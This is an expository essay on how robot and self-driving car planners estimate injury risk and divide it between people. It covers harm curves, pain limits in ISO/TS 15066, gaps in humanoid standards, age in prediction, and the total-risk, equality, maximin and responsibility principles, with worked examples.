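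*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The term *c*_area adjusts for which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Harm follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and leveling off near 1.

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour) hits a 75-kilogram adult who is crossing at 1.5 metres per second. They are moving at right angles, so cos α is zero and their relative speed is √(100 + 2.25), or about 10.1 metres per second. The adult's velocity changes by 1,500/1,575 of this, or 9.6 metres per second, while the car's changes by about 0.5. With invented coefficients of *c*₀ = 5, *c*₁ = 0.4 and *c*_area = 0, the adult's harm score is 0.24. If the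 car slows to 5 metres per second, the score drops by about four fifths, to 0.05.

If the chance of the collision is 10%, the risk at the higher speed is 0.1 × 0.24, or 0.024. Because harm in this model is a probability, the product is the chance that the adult suffers a serious injury. The planner calculates this risk for each moment along a path and keeps the highest value as that path's risk to that person, because adding the values would count the same crash several times.

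Because the planner uses MAIS3+, it gives almost no weight to a broken nose or a bruise, the kind of injury that humanoids have caused in public so far. It also counts a death the same as any other serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues intended this, since they did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

### What changes when the vehicle is a robot

The car curves are least reliable at the speeds at which robots move. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) includes a widely used curve for pedestrian deaths, based on German crash records:

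*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09*v*))

where *v* is the impact speed in kilometres per hour. It puts the chance of death at about 2.5% at 36 kilometres per hour and 35% at 70. At a walking pace of 3.6 kilometres per hour, it gives 0.14%. But at zero speed, when there is no impact at all, it still gives 0.10%. Most of the predicted danger at walking pace therefore comes from the shape of the curve and has nothing to do with the collision. This hardly matters for a car, but a robot that used the curve to compare two gentle contacts would mainly be comparing errors.

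Fitted curves can also be wrong at high speeds. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control* plots a set in which the curve for at least a minor injury becomes inconsistent with those for worse injuries once the change in velocity exceeds 85 kilometres per hour.

The momentum formula is more useful for robots because it shows how much a person's weight matters. In the car example, a 20-kilogram child's velocity would change only about 4% more than the adult's, because the car is so much heavier than either. If a 70-kilogram humanoid collided with each of them at the same relative speed, the adult's velocity would change by 70/145 of that speed and the child's by 70/90, which is 61% more. Ignoring a person's weight would therefore reduce a model's accuracy much more for a humanoid than for a car.

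The formula is only a rough guide to a fall. It assumes that both bodies can move freely and end up moving together, but a toppling robot pivots about its feet. If the robot pins somebody to the floor, that person can't move away with the blow, so the change in their velocity is a poor measure of how hard the robot crushes them.

In crash tests in Switzerland, engineers drove a 60-kilogram wheeled robot into the chest of a dummy the size of a small child. They estimated a 32% chance of serious injury at 3.1 metres per second, but found no significant risk to the chest at 1.5 metres per second or less. A heavier version of the robot hit an adult dummy in the lower leg at 3.1 metres per second, with an estimated 33% chance of breaking the shin. The percentages are similar, but the injuries differ because the child dummy was short enough for the robot to hit a more vulnerable part of the body.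 A humanoid falling onto a child or an adult could hit either of them on the head.

### Limits on how hard a robot may touch someone

Factories have a different way to judge contact between robots and people. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets limits low enough to prevent pain as well as injury. According to A3, an American trade association for the automation industry, the specification lists maximum forces and pressures for 29 areas of the body. Pain is a convenient threshold because researchers can ethically press on volunteers until it hurts, but not until they are injured. Since pain usually begins before injury, a robot that stays below the pain limit should not injure anyone.

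The limits also depend on the type of contact. Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, distinguishes contacts that trap part of the body from those in which the person can move away, and sudden impact from slow pressure. A slow push against somebody who can move is low risk. The specification forbids sharp contacts and forbids fast impacts that trap the person. It limits force for blunt surfaces and pressure for edges and corners, which concentrate the force on a small area. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a clinical trial of pain from impacts, notes that a robot can stay within the limits by moving more slowly or changing its posture.

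Much of the evidence on pain comes from a University of Mainz study, summarised in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* by DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The researchers pressed a probe with steadily increasing force against 29 sites on each of 100 healthy volunteers, aged 18 to 66, until the volunteer felt pain. Fifty-seven of the volunteers were men, and 40 were metalworkers. The median threshold was 15 newtons at the chewing muscle and 58 newtons at the pad of the index finger.

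Pain thresholds varied a lot between people. At the chewing muscle, the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 9 newtons or less, and the least sensitive tenth only at 26 or more. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds than the other volunteers. Age made little difference, but no volunteer was under 18 or over 66, so the study can't show whether that holds for children or very old people. DGUV warns that the results don't readily apply to people who are ill.

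Sources disagree about how far the published limits rest on data from these volunteers. A3 says that the list resulted from the Mainz study. A Fraunhofer IFF report published by DGUV says that the existing limits come from a literature survey and that nobody has verified them in experiments on people. The most likely explanation is that some of the limits came from the Mainz data and the rest from the literature. Fraunhofer IFF has proposed replacements based on tests that used pendulums to strike, and probes to pinch, more than 100 people.

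Even if the limits were perfect for healthy adults, people who feel pain at the same force could be injured at different forces. An 85-year-old with brittle bones might feel pain at the same force as a 30-year-old but suffer a fracture at a much lower force than the 30-year-old would. The pain limit would still protect the older person if the gap between the force that causes pain and the force that causes a fracture stayed wide enough, but the Mainz study did not measure that gap.

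The limits also can't help a robot choose between two falls if both would exceed them. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a padded humanoid arm hit a punching bag with a peak pressure of 8.0 megapascals, or 800 newtons per square centimetre. The median pain threshold at the chewing muscle was 66 newtons per square centimetre. A punching bag differs from a jaw, and the threshold was measured with slow pressure rather than a sudden blow, but a gap this large suggests that a falling humanoid would exceed the limits whichever person it hit. The car curves can rank bad outcomes, but they are least reliable at a humanoid's speeds. A designer who wants to score a humanoid's fall on a person would have to combine dummy tests, biomechanics and guesswork.

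### Which standard applies to a humanoid

ISO revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. According to Humanoid Liability, an anonymous website, the revision moved ISO/TS 15066, including its contact limits, into the standard's second part, which covers how a robot is installed and used. This doesn't extend the limits to humanoids in public places. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't apply in industry. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, adds that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when still.

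ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the industrial part of this gap. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3. She said that ISO approved the project in May 2025, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it, and they aimed to publish it around May 2028. She gave robots falling when they lose power as an example of the new hazards the standard has to address.

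The committee draft leaves out most of the cases that matter here. ISO limits it to industrial sites and excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, for example by remote control. A humanoid performing in a shopping centre could fall outside it for both reasons. For robots outside industry, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482.

National rules may come sooner. *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (Xinhua, 2026) describes a draft plan, open for comment until 23 September, to write those standards by 2028. The standards would cover testing, safety governance and ethical requirements, but the report gives no contact limits. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lagged behind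 the technology.

### Whether the forecast should include age

Age affects how badly a collision injures someone. In *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*, Schubert, Babisch and colleagues analysed German records of 3,112 pedestrians hit by passenger vehicles. Their injury models include collision speed and the pedestrian's age, sex and height relative to the bumper. Children had a higher risk of injury than young adults, and the oldest pedestrians had the highest risk of serious injury.

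Geisslinger and colleagues nonetheless leave out age, gender and quality of life, to treat people equally and to comply with ethics committees and the law in many countries. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) also holds pedestrian age fixed, to simplify the modelling and the ethics. One of the fatality curves it reproduces is for a 40-year-old victim.

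Assuming the same age for everyone still leaves an ethical problem, because it can put frailer people at greater risk. Suppose a robot must fall towards either a frail woman of 85 or a man of 25. It would hit her with probability 0.50 and him with probability 0.55. If hit, her true harm would be 0.5 and his 0.2, but the robot uses an average of 0.3 for everyone. It calculates a risk of 0.150 for falling towards her and 0.165 for falling towards him, so it falls towards her. The true risks are 0.25 and 0.11, so the robot has chosen the action with more than twice the risk of the other.

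Assuming that everybody is frail, as a precaution, doesn't help the robot choose between people, because a harm score that is the same for everyone cancels out of the comparison and leaves only the probability of contact. With a harm of 0.5 for both people, the calculated risks become 0.250 and 0.275, and the robot still falls towards the woman. The assumption is still useful in ordinary operation, where it would make the robot move more slowly and keep further away from everyone.

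Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two uses of age. A robot can use age to predict how badly someone would be hurt, or to decide how much that person's injury matters. Only the second use implies that one person is worth more than another. A designer could have the robot predict the woman's injury accurately and give equally severe injuries equal weight, whoever suffers them. This seems closer to equal treatment than pretending that her bones are as strong as the man's.

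There are reasonable objections to predicting each person's injuries. Accurate predictions would repeatedly steer the robot towards sturdy people, and a healthy young man might fairly complain that he gets hit more often because he would survive it. Whether he is right depends on how risk should be divided between people, which can't be settled by predicting injuries. The robot would also have to guess people's ages from a camera image, and its mistakes might affect some groups more than others. Once a system stores an estimated age, somebody could easily reuse it to favour people with more years left to live.

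Physical measurements avoid some of these problems. Height indicates which part of the body the robot would hit, and estimated weight indicates how violently the person would move. Neither requires the robot to label anyone as a child, but both would raise the predicted harm to most children, especially from a humanoid, for which weight matters so much. They would miss the fragility of a tall 85-year-old with osteoporosis. They are also correlated with age and sex, so a designer who uses them can't honestly claim to have ignored those traits. Still, it seems better to use these measurements openly for prediction and count everyone's injuries equally than to use one average body for everyone. Some laws restrict weighing personal traits, and whether they also forbid using those traits for prediction is a legal question.

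### How perception errors change the scores

Every number in these formulas depends on sensor readings. Geisslinger and colleagues model only the uncertainty about where other road users will go next. They acknowledge that detection, localisation and vehicle control are also uncertain. But the planner calculates risk only for the people it has detected, so it treats a path straight through someone it has missed as clear.

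An error in speed causes a proportionally larger error in calculated harm because the harm curve is steep. In the car example, the adult's velocity changed by 9.6 metres per second and the harm was 0.24. If sensor error made that change look 1 metre per second smaller, or about 10%, the calculated harm would be 0.18, which is 27% too low. An error in position mainly changes the probability of contact. The planner multiplies harm by this probability, so it can greatly underestimate the risk to a person who seems slightly further away and slightly slower than they are.

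Mistaking one kind of person for another matters more for a humanoid than for a car. If a 70-kilogram robot mistakes a 20-kilogram child for a 75-kilogram adult, it will underestimate the change in the child's velocity in a collision by 38%. A 1,500-kilogram car making the same mistake would underestimate it by about 3%.

Some researchers judge perception systems by the injuries their errors could cause. *EPSM* (2025), a safety metric for self-driving cars, converts the predicted chances of injury to a pedestrian or cyclist into a severity score from 0 to 1. If the chance of death is at least 50%, the score is between 0.8 and 1. If it is lower, but the combined chance of death or serious injury is at least 50%, the score is between 0.4 and 0.8. Anything else scores below 0.4, which *EPSM* labels as no harm. A 45% chance of death or serious injury would therefore score about 0.36 and be labeled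 as no harm. The score still rises with the danger within that range, so a planner that used the score would do better than one that used the label.

Small errors matter most when two options are almost equally bad. Suppose a falling robot calculates a risk of 0.16 to one person and 0.18 to another, and each figure could be wrong by 0.05. The ranking is then little better than chance, and it may reverse with the next camera frame. Much the same problem made Winfield's robot dither, but a falling humanoid has far less time to recover from it. A designer could tell the robot to treat risks within the margin of error as tied, pick an option at random and commit to it. But this is fair only if the errors are equally likely to favour either person, which they would not be if the detector missed more children than adults.

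## Dividing risk between people

A robot that can predict injuries has a list of numbers for each movement it could make, with one number for each person nearby. Someone still has to decide which list is best. The sturdy young man complained that accurate predictions would keep steering robots towards him, and whether they would depends on that decision. Nearly all the formulas and simulations on this question come from research on self-driving cars.

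### From whom to hit to who bears the risk

In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), the engineer Noah Goodall proposed treating a car's decisions as risk management rather than as trolley problems, which are choices about whom to hit. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into formulas. One of its examples is a car driving between a cyclist and a truck. Moving away from the cyclist and toward the truck shifts risk from the cyclist to the car's own passengers. Probably nobody will get hurt, but every position in the lane divides the risk between them in some way.

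A humanoid walking down a corridor faces much the same choice. It can pass closer to an old man on one side or a toddler on the other, and it will make this choice far more often than it falls over.

Describing the choice in terms of risk may not always avoid the trolley problem's question of whom to sacrifice. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the German ethics commission on automated driving, which ruled out sacrificing innocent people to save others. The commission did allow programming that reduces the number of victims, provided that the decision concerns probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims would be. This condition is easy to meet when engineers write the program, but harder half a second before a robot lands on one of two people it has already detected.

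The philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair have written a book on such dilemmas. Hölzer (2025) reviews it in *Enter Technico* and reports their view that the public has to decide whom to save, like it or not. They seem to be right that the choice remains. If one movement gives an adult a 90% chance of serious injury and the only alternative gives a child the same chance, the probabilities hardly change the problem. Thinking in terms of risk still helps because one set of formulas can cover both this emergency and the walk down the corridor.

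### How the planner chooses a path

At each time step, the 2022 planner from Geisslinger and colleagues, whose injury formula the previous section explained, generates possible paths and estimates the risk each one poses to each road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and keeps only those at the highest level that any path reaches. It then gives each remaining path a penalty and follows the one with the lowest penalty until the next time step, when it starts again from everyone's new positions.

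The sorting step includes a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. The planner scores each valid path by adding penalties for risk, slow progress and discomfort, so without the limit, a large enough saving in time could outweigh the danger of overtaking a slow cyclist. If the risk of overtaking exceeds the limit and the risk of staying behind doesn't, the car stays behind, however slow the cyclist is. If no valid path exists, the planner considers only risk.

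Geisslinger and colleagues don't say what the limit should be. They point out that speed limits and rules on safe distances already set one implicitly, and that it can't be zero, because a car allowed no risk could never move. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) tries to derive a figure by comparing self-driving cars with other kinds of transport. It reports that lower limits can reduce risk in simulation. It is harder to find a comparison for a robot carrying boxes through a shopping centre. People accept danger from traffic partly because they want to travel, so shoppers who get nothing from the robot could reasonably demand a much lower limit.

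The limit won't help a humanoid that has already tripped between two people, since falling in any direction would probably exceed it. It could help earlier, by making the robot wait for a crowd to pass or take a longer route around a play area. During the fall, the robot's choice of direction depends on how its planner weighs risk.

### Three principles, three answers

The planner combines three principles. The total-risk principle, which the planning literature calls the Bayes principle, favours the path with the lowest average risk across the *n* people involved:

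average risk = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₙ) / *n*

Here *R* is each person's risk, meaning probability times harm. The equality principle favours the path on which people's risks differ least:

inequality = sum of |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| over all pairs of people / number of pairs

The maximin principle favours the path on which the worst possible harm to any one person is smallest, however unlikely that harm is:

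maximin cost = (largest *H*ᵢ)^*k*

*H* is the harm to each person, and *k* is a number of at least 1 that the designer chooses.

As an invented example, suppose a robot has three options, each of which endangers two people, A and B:

| Option | A: probability, harm | B: probability, harm | Average risk | Inequality | Worst harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.5 |
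| 2 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The total-risk principle picks option 2, equality picks option 1 and maximin picks option 3. Geisslinger and colleagues think no single principle is enough, so their planner multiplies each cost by a weight and adds them up. (It also subtracts something for people who created the danger, which the next section discusses.) With all three weights set to 1, the result depends on *k*:

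| *k* | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.543 | 0.238 |

The robot chooses the option with the lowest cost, which is option 3 when *k* is 1 and option 1 when *k* is 3. The choice switches when *k* is about 2.8. Under option 3, person A will almost certainly be hit, but fairly gently. Under option 1, both people will probably escape, but each has a one in five chance of a much harder blow. People could reasonably disagree about which is better.

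The planner includes *k* because the maximin cost leaves out the probability of a collision. That probability is usually small, so without *k* the maximin cost would be much larger than the other two costs. An engineer might therefore raise *k* from 2 to 3 to put the numbers on a similar scale, and in this example that would change who gets hurt and how badly. The reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied carry the same danger, because teams had tuned them by trial and error.

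Oddly, the formulas also make what happens to A and B depend on whether the robot has noticed somebody who is in no danger. Suppose *k* stays at 3 and a third person, C, is standing out of reach and faces no risk under any option. The cost of option 1 becomes 0.258 and that of option 3 becomes 0.215, so the robot switches back to option 3. C's presence lowers the average risks, which gives the maximin cost more influence. Option 1 also no longer treats everyone equally, since C is safer than A and B. A designer could fix this by counting only people whom at least one option endangers.

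### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, covering cities, countryside and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were made by hand to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they looked at the 100 highest risks that each planner produced for each group of road users.

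Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone, compared with the standard planner. The car's occupants faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less than under the selfish planner. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants because they are hurt more badly in a crash.

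In the crashes that occurred in the simulation, total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. The evidence is therefore stronger that the ethical planner reduces calculated risk, which it was designed to minimise, than that it reduces injuries.

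The simulated road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, whereas a real pedestrian might jump back. Geisslinger and colleagues set the three weights equal only as an example and leave the real values to user studies and public agreement. The comparison shows that considering other people helps, but it can't show that this mixture of principles is the right one.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) criticise the 2022 planner for calculating risk only from the car's point of view. They argue that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter, because a crash may hurt one more than the other and one may be better able to predict what the other will do. For example, a driver knows much less about a car in their blind spot than that car's driver knows about theirs. The criticism about injury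 seems unfair, since the planner's injury formula already calculates harm separately for each party. However, the planner does fail to account for differences in how well each party can predict the other.

Their own planner can minimise the car's risk (egoistic), everyone else's risk (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). They ran it in 683 scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions and the rest involved merging or highway driving. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting increased the car's risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. These percentages have different baselines, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the combined risk cost was never higher under the collective setting than under the egoistic one. The altruistic setting had the worst combined risk cost because it put the car at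 considerable risk without consistently making others much safer.

The collective planner also drove differently depending on how well others could predict it. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly sure what it would do, and dropped back to a wider gap when they weren't. Similar behavior would be valuable in a humanoid, because strangers may find its next step hard to guess. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models that estimate it barely exist yet. As in the earlier simulations, the other vehicles didn't react. The planner also ignored any risk that the other road users posed to each other. That omission would be serious for a falling robot, which might knock an adult onto a child.

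Passengers may be willing to accept some extra risk. In Krügel and Uhl's survey about a version of the trolley problem with a continuous range of choices, participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users.

Li and Okhrin (2025) train a driving agent with a cost that combines the probability and severity of collisions, so the agent learns how to divide risk as it learns to drive. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) assesses planned movements against the reasons of the people they affect. These include road users, policymakers and society at large, who may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. With either approach, someone still has to decide which principles are good.

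### Whether risks to different people add up

The total-risk principle assumes that harms to different people can be added together. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined having a limited supply of a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance. He argued that each person stands to lose only their own life, so nobody suffers a loss five times as great as the one person's.

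Taurek is right that nobody experiences the sum. But suppose we can save only one of two people, so a coin toss is clearly fair, and then a third person arrives who needs the same help as the second. If we still toss the coin, the third person's life makes no difference to the decision, and that seems hard to justify to them. Some philosophers therefore prefer a weighted lottery, which would save the five with a probability of five in six.

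A coin toss looks worse when robots use it as a rule, because they apply the rule many times. If robots tossed a coin whenever they had to hit either one person or five, and every hit was fatal, they would kill an average of three people per dilemma, compared with one if they always hit the single person.

Geisslinger and colleagues apply their 2021 formulas to the trolley problem and find that only the total-risk principle distinguishes between killing one person and killing five. The worst harm is the same in both cases, and so is the inequality, because each case has five pairs in which one person dies and the other doesn't. Any positive weight on total risk therefore makes the car hit the one. In a variant, the five would only be injured, with a harm of 0.2 each. Total risk is then 1 either way, while equality and maximin both favour injuring the five.

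If a sixth injured person is added to that variant, following the total-risk principle alone would mean killing one person to spare six people an injury. Many people will find this hard to accept. The objection is weaker against the 2022 planner, which measures harm as the probability of a serious injury. A harm of 0.2 means a 20% chance of a serious injury, so six such harms amount to 1.2 serious injuries on average. Comparing that with one serious injury is much more reasonable than letting bruises add up to a death. The objection applies fully if a designer scores harm by severity instead, so that a bruise counts as 0.01.

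### Sharing a danger by lottery

Lotteries can be useful even if the numbers count, because they can divide a risk between people when no single movement can. In the example of the frail woman and the sturdy man, the robot exposes her to a risk of 0.25 if it falls towards her and him to a risk of 0.11 if it falls towards him. Under the total-risk principle, he bears all of the risk. If the robot instead fell towards him 69% of the time and towards her 31% of the time, each would face a risk of about 0.076, which would answer his complaint.

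The lottery would also raise the total risk by nearly 40%, from 0.11 to 0.153. If the woman lost the draw, the manufacturer would have to explain why its robot fell on her when another direction was less than half as dangerous. The maximin principle also counts against the lottery, because any chance of falling towards her allows the worst harm, 0.5, which the robot could have ruled out.

A lottery that equalises risk therefore seems to add too much expected harm when the options differ this much. It is more attractive when they are nearly tied, since it then adds almost none. Designers could also address the man's complaint by reducing the number of falls or padding the robot, which would make both people safer.

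### Making people equal by making them less safe

Pursuing equality can mean making one person worse off without benefiting anyone, a problem philosophers call levelling down. Geisslinger and colleagues give an extreme example with two options. The first is certain to kill two people. The second gives one of them a 1% chance of a harm of 0.01 and leaves the other unharmed. Under the equality principle, the first option is better because it treats both people equally.

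This is one reason why they combine equality with other principles, but the combination doesn't always solve the problem. For example, in option 1 from the earlier table, A and B each face a 0.2 probability of a harm of 0.5. An option 4 could keep A's risk the same but reduce B's probability to 0.04. Option 4 is better, since B is safer and A is no worse off. But with equal weights and *k* at 1, option 4 scores 0.64 and option 1 scores 0.60, where lower is better, because the average risk falls by 0.04 while inequality rises by 0.08. A robot choosing between them would therefore pick option 1, which puts B at greater risk without making A any safer.

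The formulas imply that, with any number of people, the planner can prefer a path that endangers one person without helping anyone else whenever the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk. Keeping the equality weight at or below half prevents this. The 2,000 scenarios used equal weights, so the planner in that test had this flaw, though it may not have mattered often because such paths may be rare on a road.

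It may be better to drop the equality principle and give extra weight to high risks. The philosopher Derek Parfit called a similar view about welfare the priority view. It holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, but that equality has no value in itself. One simple way to give high risks extra weight is to have the robot minimize the sum of the squares of people's risks. Doubling a person's risk then quadruples its contribution to the sum, but reducing anyone's risk always lowers the sum, so the robot would choose option 4 over option 1.

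This doesn't get rid of the tuning numbers, because the choice still depends on the exponent. In the original example, the squares add up to exactly 0.020 for both option 1 and option 2. Any exponent above 2 favours option 1, where A and B share the risk equally, and any exponent between 1 and 2 favours option 2, where the total is lower. But the designer would at least be choosing how much extra protection to give people at high risk, which is easier to explain to the public than a number that puts costs on the same scale.

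### Protecting whoever is worst off

The maximin principle is associated with the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair principles are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Derek Leben applied maximin to cars in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). His algorithm estimates each person's chance of surviving each possible action. It then compares the lowest chance under each action and picks the action where that chance is highest. He argues that any self-interested person would agree to this if they didn't know which of the people involved they would be.

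Suppose swerving left gives two pedestrians survival chances of 30% and 90%, while swerving right gives both 40%. Leben's algorithm swerves right. Compared with swerving left, this raises the worse-off pedestrian's chance by 10 percentage points and lowers the other's by 50, so the expected number of survivors falls from 1.2 to 0.8.

Geoff Keeling criticised the proposal in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). According to Geisslinger and colleagues, his objections include that maximin gives undue weight to the claims of the worst-off, and that a measure based on survival can't properly compare a likely minor injury with an unlikely grave one. They add their own example with two options. In one, a single person has a 1% chance of a harm of 1 and everyone else in a group is safe. In the other, that person and the whole group are certain to suffer a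 harm of 0.99. Maximin selects the second option, no matter how large the group is.

The veil of ignorance also gives maximin less support than it appears to. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had an equal chance of being anyone would choose the highest average welfare. If harm means the chance of a serious injury, someone equally likely to be A or B in the example faces an 8% chance of one under option 2 and 13% under option 3. A self-interested person would therefore pick option 2, while maximin requires option 3. Maximin makes more sense when nobody knows the probabilities. Geisslinger and colleagues themselves describe it as a strategy for that situation, yet much of their planner's work is estimating those probabilities.

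According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the 2022 planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Opposition isn't much of a fault, because if the three principles always agreed, two would be unnecessary. The objection about context is more serious, and maximin is a good example. In applying maximin, the planner ignores the probability of a collision, but its harm score is itself the probability that the collision would cause a serious injury. It therefore treats a one-in-a-million collision that would injure someone half the time as worse than a certain collision that would injure someone 40% of the time. It is hard to think of a reason to count one of these probabilities and ignore the other.

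Maximin is also hard to apply literally when predictions are uncertain. The probability distribution around each predicted position is bell-shaped and never reaches zero, so every path carries some chance of hitting every nearby person. To make maximin useful, a designer has to decide which collisions are too unlikely to count, and that threshold is a moral choice much like *k*.

Maximin may still deserve some weight when a humanoid robot is falling. The robot may be unable to distinguish a 20% chance of hitting a child from a 40% chance, but still predict fairly reliably that the child would be hurt more than the adult. When probability estimates are that uncertain, giving extra weight to the worst injury is a sensible precaution. Maximin shouldn't be the only rule, and it would be better with a way to break ties. Leximin adds one by comparing the second-worst-off people when the worst-off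 are tied, and so on up the list. It would save the five in the trolley problem, where ordinary maximin produces a tie.

### When the robot carries nobody

Much of the benefit in the car simulations came from protecting pedestrians and other drivers at the expense of people in the car, but most humanoids carry no passengers. A humanoid can protect bystanders by damaging itself, which costs money but doesn't injure anyone. Geisslinger and colleagues leave property damage out of their harm score because preventing injuries clearly takes priority, and the same reasoning would let a robot break its own hands to avoid hitting a child. The controller from Meng and colleagues protects the hands above all, which is the wrong priority for use in public.

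The altruistic setting that performed worst in the tests by Tolksdorf and colleagues is therefore a sensible default for a robot with nobody aboard. A care robot carrying a patient is more like a car, since the patient could be hurt if the robot dropped itself to the floor.

Once a robot with no passenger has accepted all the damage to itself that could help, any remaining danger falls on bystanders. This makes the choice harder in one respect than it is for a car with passengers. The passengers chose to get in and benefit from the journey, which is some reason for them to bear part of its risk. Two shoppers standing beside a robot usually neither chose to use it nor benefit from what it is doing, so this reason can't help choose between them.

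Programmers who adapt the car planner also need to remove the robot from its list of people. If they leave the robot in with a harm of zero, it plays the same role as the safe third party C in the earlier example. With *k* at 3, that alone would make the robot switch from option 1 to option 3 and raise A's chance of being hit from 20% to 90%.

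## Whether people who created the danger should get less protection

Two shoppers beside a falling robot usually have equal claims to safety. If one of them shoved it over as a joke, many people would say that shopper should bear more of the danger. The principle that a person responsible for a danger may fairly bear more of it is plausible in clear cases like this one, but it is hard to build into a robot, because a robot can observe what people do much more easily than why they do it.

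### Liability to harm

The idea that people who created a danger should get less protection comes from the ethics of self-defence. McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, says that a person is liable to harm when, because of how they have acted, harming them would neither wrong them nor violate their rights. Unlike deserving harm, being liable to it gives no reason to harm someone when nobody needs to get hurt.

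Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. Judith Jarvis Thomson defended the view that it is enough that the person will violate your rights unless you stop them. On this view, if a villain pushes a man off a cliff and he will crush you unless you kill him first, the man is liable. McMahan thinks he is not, because he isn't responsible for the threat. But McMahan doesn't require blame either. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. He argues that the driver is liable for having chosen to drive, knowing that this carried a tiny risk to others.

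In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), the philosopher Antti Kauppinen applies this idea to accidents. In one case, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can't brake in time, so she must either hit all three or swerve onto the footpath and hit a pedestrian. In a second case, misleading signs send three marathon runners onto an open road, and the driver faces the same choice. Kauppinen thinks the driver should hit the students in the first case but swerve into the pedestrian in the second. Both groups caused the danger, but only the students could have known that they were.

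He sets three conditions for being responsible for a dangerous situation. The person must have been in a position to know that their action created a real risk, must have had an alternative that was not unreasonably burdensome, and must have acted voluntarily. Anyone who meets all three is liable, and whoever controls the vehicle should shift the risk towards them, ideally in proportion to how liable they are, unless another moral consideration outweighs this.

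Unlike an attacker, the students don't threaten Sven themselves but only force somebody else to choose. Kauppinen replies that the unfairness is the same, since the students took the risk and Sven would suffer for it. He also draws on T. M. Scanlon's view that people have a weaker complaint about a harm if they had a real chance to avoid it.

This is persuasive when the risks are about equal, because responsibility then only breaks a tie. It is harder to accept that three young people should die because of a foolish race when one person could die instead. Kauppinen's rule takes precedence over minimising harm, with exceptions for things like catastrophes. It therefore doesn't specify how much less harm to a careless person should count than harm to a careful one, which a planner needs if it chooses by adding up harms.

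### A discount on risk

The car planner from Geisslinger and colleagues gives each road user a responsibility value *r*, which is at least 0 and always below 1. It uses this value to discount that person's risk *R* in the total-risk part of the cost:

discounted average risk = [(1 − *r*₁)*R*₁ + … + (1 − *r*ₙ)*R*ₙ] / *n*

An *r* of 0.5 means the planner would accept up to two units of risk to a fully careless person to spare a careful person one unit.

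Suppose turning gives a careful person a 0.10 chance of serious injury, while continuing gives a careless person a 0.15 chance. Under the total-risk principle, the robot turns. With the discount, the careless person's risk counts as 0.15 × (1 − *r*). If *r* exceeds one third, this is below 0.10 and the robot continues. Over 100 such situations, it would seriously injure about 15 careless people instead of about 10 careful ones.

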